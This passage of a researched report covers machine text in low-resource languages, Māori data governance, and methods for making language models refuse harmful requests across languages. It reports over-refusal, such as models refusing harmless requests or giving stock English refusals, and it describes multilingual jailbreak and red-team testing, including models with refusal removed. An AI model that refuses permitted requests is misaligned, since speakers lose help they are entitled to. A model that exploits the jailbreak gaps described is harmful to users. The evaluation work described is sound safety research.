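After ten rounds, replacing the original data with machine text gives ten times the original error. Adding machine text to the original data gives at most 1.55 times the original error after ten rounds, and never more than about 1.64 times, however long the process continues. Experiments with small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern, with performance falling when machine text replaced the stories and holding up when the stories stayed in the training set.

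This is a strong reply to the prediction that collapse is inevitable, and it applies partly to small languages. The rare word in the example would never vanish if the original text stayed in every training set. But the first model in these experiments learned from clean human text, while much of the machine text in a small language comes from systems that never learned the language properly and make consistent errors. If a translation system always uses the word for "beaver" to mean "time", more of its output makes the mistake look more established.

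Keeping the human text also requires identifying it. Detectors of machine translation are unreliable in low-resource languages, and even old archives may contain machine translations, since people were posting them years before ChatGPT.

Not all machine text is harmful, as the experiment with translated English web pages showed. Corrected Welsh biographies may help in the same way, and Evans hopes they will improve how models write Welsh. The danger comes from unchecked text in a language the translation system handles badly.

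No one appears to have observed the whole loop in a real low-resource language. Judah and the Wikimedia committee documented machine text on small Wikipedias, and Guerreiro and colleagues traced some hallucinated translations to faulty text in a model's web-crawled training data. To connect these parts of the loop, researchers would have to follow particular errors from one model's output to a published page and then into a later model, or train matched models with and without the suspect pages.

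In slides on AI and data governance, Taiuru says that generative AI is very good at Māori but also produces its own dialect. He does not describe the dialect's features or measure how often they appear. If linguists did, they could check whether the same features were spreading in newly published Māori and in the output of later models.

### What communities gain

Refusing these tools also has a drawback. Surangika Ranathunga, a Sri Lankan researcher at Massey University in New Zealand, warns in the university's *AI speaks English* that people will shift towards the languages that AI supports best. Many languages still have no spelling checker. Most tutoring software is for English, and a child who can get help with mathematics only in English has another reason to use that language.

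Ranathunga's team has spent three years building a collection of more than 100,000 parallel sentences for translation between Sinhala, Tamil and English. Google helped fund it, and the Sri Lankan government is considering translation systems that could build on it. Ranathunga wants researchers to share data and models openly. She also wants countries to host their own systems, because users of foreign services send their data abroad and lose control of it.

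Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted to transcribe decades of its Māori-language radio recordings without doing it by hand. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how the broadcaster worked with a local data company to build Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) gives the accuracy of Te Hiku Media's speech recognition as 92% and cites Time magazine's report that it outperformed similar attempts by large technology companies.

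If that figure counts words, about eight in every hundred are still wrong, so a transcript needs checking before anyone publishes it. But the tool transcribes what a Māori speaker said, so errors are easier to find than in an invented article because a listener can replay the recording.

### Who controls Māori data

Te Hiku Media also had to decide who else could use the recordings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's archive holds around 1,000 hours of Māori speech, contributed with full consent, and that contributors retain ownership. At 120 words a minute, this would be about seven million words, much of it everyday speech that a web crawl would not find. A company trying to improve its models' Māori would have good reason to want the recordings.

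Five iwi (tribes) of New Zealand's far north collectively own Te Hiku Media, according to RNZ, and a government fund has supported its language platform, Papa Reo, since 2020. Kukutai (2024) describes the licences Te Hiku Media wrote for its tools. They are based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, in which the holder of data looks after it for others and has duties to them. The organisation's own article, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, links guardianship to Māori self-determination and control over data.

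The Papa Reo licence grants access only to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. The Kaituhi licence, issued under the broadcaster's full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian.

Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, explains the reason for such limits in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026). She compares collecting Māori data to surveying and taking Māori land. She thinks foreign companies will take the value out of the community and then sell Māori people information about their own knowledge and ancestry. She and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and store it on their own land. CBC News reports that some First Nations in Canada are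 also turning to AI systems whose content the community controls.

The National Library of Wales publishes text openly, partly so that companies will train on it and improve their models' Welsh. Te Hiku Media's licences let the Māori community refuse uses it objects to, and the community accepts that outside models may learn Māori from poorer sources. If Te Hiku published openly, ordinary chatbots might write better Māori, which would help speakers who have no other tool. But companies would have no duty to keep the service cheap, respect restrictions on sacred knowledge or correct mixed-up dialects.

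A community can realistically refuse access to its data only if it can build tools itself or find a partner it trusts. Te Hiku Media had an archive, engineers and seven years of public funding. For a language without these, refusing access may leave speakers with bad tools or none. Papa Reo aims to help by letting smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools on its platform. Licences cannot remove text that crawlers have already copied, so they protect recordings and new material better than old web pages.

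Most of the people who discuss control in these accounts come from New Zealand and Canada. Yoruba writers have a much larger audience than Māori writers, and Quechua writers work in several countries and in considerably different varieties of the language. Either group might weigh reach against control differently, and learning their preferences would require asking them rather than inferring from the choices of Te Hiku Media or the National Library of Wales.

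## Methods that reduce the gap and what they cost

Developers have four main ways to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably in low-resource languages. They can train it on refusals in those languages, carry over what it learned in English, translate requests into English, or add a second model that checks the conversation. These methods can make the model refuse harmless requests, answer in the wrong language or write less well, and few studies measure all three problems. Separate methods improve fluency. For example, dictionary word lists helped models write Acehnese and Hitu.

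### Refusal training in several languages

The most direct method is to train a model on refusals in each language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful questions in 12 European languages. Each question comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, all written by language models. The paper uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable without a separate reward model.

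The training started from two versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed. The team compared several training mixes, including these three:

- **English only:** 2,889 examples.
- **High-resource:** 17,334 examples in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese.
- **Balanced:** 34,668 examples in all 12 languages.

The table gives averages for the other six languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. A model judge scored fluency and correctness from 1 to 5 on 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence. Correctness means that the answer does what the task asks.

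| Model and training | Harmful answers | Answers in the user's language | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Meta's own version | 18.5% | 99.7% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 8B, refusal removed | 59.0% | 84.4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8B, English only | 3.3% | 49.1% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 8B, high-resource | 3.8% | 69.3% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 8B, balanced | 6.0% | 70.3% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 70B, Meta's own version | 4.4% | 100% | 3.8 | 4.0 |
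| 70B, refusal removed | 68.7% | 99.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 70B, English only | 9.1% | 99.9% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 70B, high-resource | 5.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 70B, balanced | 0.8% | 99.8% | 4.1 | 3.3 |

(These averages come from the paper's figures for each language, because a few of its printed averages do not match them.)

In the larger model, the balanced mix was clearly the safest. English-only training left 19.8% of answers harmful in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. The balanced mix also had twelve times as many examples as the English-only set, but quantity probably explains only part of its advantage, because the high-resource mix had six times as many and lowered the harmful rate only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Including examples in the six languages themselves seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

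The order is reversed for the smaller model, where English-only training is the safest of the three. The paper's text describes the balanced mix as the safest for both models, but its results for the smaller model contradict this.

Safety training also made the smaller model more likely to answer in the wrong language. After English-only training, it answered Slovak questions in Slovak only 23.4% of the time. The balanced mix did not prevent this, and the share of French questions answered in French fell to 22.3%. The team appears to have measured these rates on the harmful test questions, where most answers were refusals. A Slovak speaker would therefore often receive a safe answer in the wrong language, which the attack success rate does not measure. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B has the same problem. It gave harmful answers to only about 1% of questions in the six languages, but almost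 always refused with the same English sentence.

The larger model kept to the user's language, but its correctness score fell from 4.2 to between 3.3 and 3.6. Over-refusal could be one reason, since every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, but the team did not test for it. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed. The smaller model's fluency and correctness scores are less reliable, because some columns in the two tables are identical, which suggests a copying error.

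The team also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. English examples kept the harmful rate at or below 6.2% in all 12 languages, including Latvian. Latvian examples lowered it to 8.1% in Latvian but left it at 35% in English. English training therefore worked better than Latvian training, even in Latvian. This model had learned to refuse before someone removed the behaviour, so a model that never learned to refuse may respond differently.

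All 12 languages have far more text than Yoruba or Quechua. The method also depends on models that can write a good refusal in the language, identify the language and recognise harm in it. A researcher who checked 100 examples per language through machine translation found that every preferred answer was a refusal, but that only 57 of the 100 "harmful" German answers were dangerous. Errors would probably be more common in languages with less text.

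Careful filtering can reduce the amount of data a developer needs. The systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another experiment it covers, training a model on entirely harmless text in new languages weakened its safety. A developer who trains a model to improve its Yoruba therefore has to test again whether it refuses harmful requests.

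### Training towards the English standard

Poor translations can make preference training fail, as they may have done in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own behaviour in English as the standard instead. They measure how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

reward gap = (log P(safe answer) / its number of tokens) − (log P(unsafe answer) / its number of tokens)

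For Llama 3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. e^1.58 is about 4.9, so a typical token in a safe English answer was nearly five times as probable as one in an unsafe answer. In Bengali and Swahili, the two were almost equally probable.

Training then minimises the squared difference between each example's gap in the target language and the original model's gap in English:

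loss = (β × target gap − English gap)²

β is a scaling factor, which was 1 for Llama. At the average gaps, the Bengali loss is (0.04 − 1.58)², or 2.37. If training raises the Bengali gap to 1.00, the loss falls to 0.34. A second term keeps the model's internal activations for English prompts close to their original values.

The method needs little data. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English prompts with paired answers and machine-translated them into six languages, for 700 pairs in total. The method does use paired answers in each language, although the review describes it as not requiring them. The next table shows the share of MultiJail prompts that a model failed to refuse properly, before and after training.

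| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.6% → 2.2% | 49.5% → 12.4% | 37.8% → 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5% → 0.6% | 20.3% → 16.5% | 14.6% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% → 7.3% | 73.0% → 53.7% | 98.1% → 92.4% |

With the same 700 pairs, DPO lowered Llama's failure rate in Swahili by less than one percentage point. The new method did better, but it barely helped Qwen in Swahili. Qwen often gave irrelevant answers, which this test counts as failures. It scored only 2.4 out of 10 for following ordinary instructions in Swahili, and refusal training cannot do much for a model that does not understand the request.

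Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary use. Llama's average instruction-following score stayed about the same (5.17 before, 5.25 after), while its knowledge score in Swahili fell from 40.6 to 38.7. Without the term that protects English, the model became slightly safer, but its instruction-following score fell to 4.86.

The method depends on good safety training in the reference language. When the team used Bengali as the reference instead of English, Llama's average failure rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. For Qwen, Chinese was a better reference than English.

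### English requests with refusals in other languages

*English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the language of the request or the language of the answer matters more for safety, using MultiJail prompts with Llama 3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the share of harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, counting only prompts that the model answered in the requested language in all three conditions.

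| Request | Answer | Llama 3-8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language | Low-resource language | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| English | Low-resource language | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Low-resource language | English | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Putting the request in English helped a little, but having the models answer in English helped much more. This suggests the models often detected the harm but had not learned to refuse in the language of the answer, which fits Aziz and colleagues' account.

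The E-Proxy training method keeps harmful requests in English, adds an instruction to answer in another language, and pairs each request with a standard refusal in that language. Combining 50 requests with ten languages produced 500 examples, and none of the requests had to be translated. In the three low-resource languages, Llama's rate of harmful responses fell from 25.1% to 0.1%, and DeepSeek's fell from 29.7% to about 1%.

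Training Llama on translated requests lowered the rate to 2.0%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions outside English fell from 47.0% to 25.2%, about what guessing among four options would give. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to models learning to refuse regardless of the request. With E-Proxy, accuracy was 44.2%. These accuracy scores are only indirect evidence about over-refusal, because refusing to explain a medicine's side effects is a different failure from missing a multiple-choice answer.

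The results of E-Proxy and reward-gap training are hard to compare because their evaluations differ. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as failures. The E-Proxy team translated answers into English and scored them with a small safety classifier, which would probably label harmless nonsense as safe.

Neither team tested a language as small as Twi or Quechua. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts in four African languages usually produce little of the refusal signal seen in English, so these methods may have less to build on. But they measured activations without applying this kind of training, so their results do not show that it would fail.

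Another option is to train a model to copy a stronger model's refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training three small models on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts. According to the review, training on unfiltered answers raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points, because ambiguous refusals made poor training examples for the smaller models.

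Over-refusal often gets less attention than harmful answers, but *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that aims to keep it low. The method learns a safety prompt, a sequence of numbers placed before the user's text. Aziz and colleagues' calibrated classifier caused a small measured rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

### Translating into English

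A developer can also leave the model unchanged, translate the request into English, and translate the model's English answer back into the original language.

RefusEU tested translation with EuroLLM-9B, a European model that covers all 12 of the paper's languages. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, translated answers scored better than direct ones for fluency and correctness in the six languages with less text. The 70-billion-parameter model gained little. The comparison used harmless tasks, so it did not measure how often the system would refuse harmful ones.

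Telling a model to think and answer in English improved safety in the E-Proxy tests. In the low-resource languages, Llama's harmful rate fell from 25.1% to 5.4%, and DeepSeek's from 29.7% to 12.4%. The method needs no training, but the user receives an English answer unless another system translates it.

Translation can add errors both when the request is translated into English and when the answer is translated back. If a system preserves the meaning of 95% of requests and 80% of answers, only 76% of exchanges keep their meaning in both directions, assuming the errors are independent. A mistranslated request can hide harm or make a harmless question sound dangerous, and a mistranslated answer can make safe advice unsafe, for example by changing "antibiotics" to "insecticides".

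Translating only for a safety check avoids part of this problem. The user still gets the model's original answer, and a translation error affects only whether the check lets it through. The review cites Bell and colleagues (2025), who found that translating text into English before classifying its toxicity worked better than using multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Translation can still soften insults or lose local meanings. Another team covered in the review developed a way to preserve toxicity when translating Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, because ordinary translation may remove the wording a safety check relies on.

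### Separate moderation models

A moderation model classifies the request, the answer or both as safe or harmful. It does not change how the main model writes, and a developer can replace it without retraining the main model. But it can block harmless conversations, and it has to work in the language being used.

Researchers often measure such models by F1, which combines their precision and recall in flagging harmful texts:

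F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 0.9, F1 is 0.9. If recall falls to 0.4 in another language and precision stays the same, F1 drops to 0.55.

PolyGuard is a moderation model for 17 languages. The RefusEU team used it alongside Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, to filter questions in European languages. Their results differed often enough that the team kept only questions both models had flagged.

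The evidence for African languages is thinner. The review describes UbuntuGuard, from 2026, as the first safety benchmark for African languages that tests models against written policies. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research from the same year in which the F1 scores of English-centred moderation models fell sharply when prompts were fully localised to African languages. PolyGuard's results in European languages are therefore a poor guide to how well a moderation model would work in Hausa or Yoruba.

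Local data can help. The review covers three examples from Asia:

- **SEALGuard** trained on 266,000 prompts in nine languages, and its defence success rate was 48% better than Llama Guard's.
- **CultureGuard** used 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, and native speakers checked the data.
- **LionGuard 2**, built for Singapore, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Adding carelessly translated training data made it worse.

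The LionGuard result does not contradict Bell and colleagues' findings. They translated texts for an existing English classifier, whereas LionGuard's developers tried using translations to train a new one.

False alarms matter because most conversations are harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful. A moderation model that flags 2% of harmless messages would block about 20 of them for every harmful message it receives, and one that flags 8% would block about 80. A model that wrongly flags many harmless messages in a language could make a chatbot much less useful to speakers of that language, even if the chatbot's measured rate of harmful answers is very low.

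### How the methods compare

An empty cell in the table means that the main results don't include that measurement. The harmful rates follow different definitions, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

| Method | Languages tested | Safety gain in lower-resource languages | Over-refusal | Fluency | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced refusal training, Llama 70B (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*) | 12 European | Harmful answers 68.7% → 0.8%, after removal of refusal | | 4.0 → 4.1 out of 5 | 34,668 examples |
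| Reward-gap training, Llama 8B (Zhao and colleagues) | 7, including Bengali and Swahili | Failures to refuse 49.5% → 12.4% in Bengali, 37.8% → 10.8% in Swahili | | | 700 pairs |
| E-Proxy, Llama 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 10, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | Harmful answers 25.1% → 0.1% | Indirect: multiple-choice accuracy 47.0% → 44.2% | | 500 examples |
| Instruction to answer in English, Llama 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | The same 10 | Harmful answers 25.1% → 5.4% | | | None |
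| Translation into English and back, Llama 8B (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*) | 12 European | | | Better than direct answers | A translation model |
| SEALGuard moderation model (*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*) | 9 Southeast Asian | Defence success rate 48% better than Llama Guard's | | | 266,000 prompts |

The table's largest omission is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused every request would have a harmful response rate of zero, so a safety gain means little without a test on harmless requests in the same language.

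The review confirms that the choice of languages is also narrow. It selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records and found few safety benchmarks for African languages and little testing of the repair methods in them. It also argues that gains from these methods will stay small where pretraining included too little text in a language. The review omits E-Proxy and RefusEU, but neither would fill the gap in African languages.

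Some methods in the review don't require full retraining. One copies the layers that matter most for safety from a well-aligned model into a model specialised in another language. Another edits a small set of weights. Both reduced harmful answers with little loss on general tests, which makes them attractive where data is scarce. Speakers of the language are still needed to check the results.

### Testing with native speakers

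Automated tests take little time and computing power. The six-language test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* took about two hours on a consumer computer, including translation and labelling. But *TukaBench* showed that models used as judges can be least reliable in the languages where the tested models do worst.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that native speakers try to elicit harmful answers in their own languages and that developers check models used as judges separately for each language. It also proposes three levels of coverage: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. For jailbreaks, it advises covering more languages, since an attacker can choose any language.

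The Forum gives no prices, but checking the answers takes many hours. Two models answering 699 prompts produce 1,398 answers per language. At two minutes per answer, one reader would need about 47 hours, and three independent readers would need about 140 hours in total. Tests about biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks also need readers with expertise in the subject. Export-control laws may restrict who can see the prompts, and translators and online translation services can leak them.

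Native speakers can also find problems that no translated test contains. The Forum describes a challenge organised by Singapore's government in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models in regional languages. They elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes, including some specific to their own communities.

### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI safety institutes can share this work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Singapore-led exercise that the Frontier Model Forum cites. The exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

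The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. People and software translated them from English, and native speakers checked the translations. A model judge and human annotators labelled each answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. Where they disagreed, the human label counted.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but the results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest and protection of intellectual property the strongest. Annotators also noted several problems that a single safety score would miss:

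- Answers mixed languages in every language except English and French.
- Hallucinations and gibberish were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.
- In five languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.
- In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, refusals were less direct, which the annotators linked to politeness.

Indirect refusals are easy to mislabel, as are warnings followed by harmful help. The Forum reports that the model judge's labels differed most from people's labels in Japanese and Telugu, so its errors were not limited to languages with little text.

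Vij and colleagues describe the findings as indicative. The main results come from one run per language, and most languages had few annotators. Some translated prompts kept English names, so they mixed languages. They recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, running tests several times, and having more annotators check each other's work.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also reports that the two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Swahili speaker might gain more from switching models than from switching to English.

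Some institutes had more control over the exercise than others. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders alongside Singapore. Australia and Japan also ran some of the tests themselves, in Mandarin and Japanese. Kenya's team labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the report, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record that Kenya chose the models, defined the measures or had the right to repeat the test. Te Hiku Media's licences let a community control who uses its recordings, but Kenya had no comparable control over how the institutes tested models in Kiswahili.
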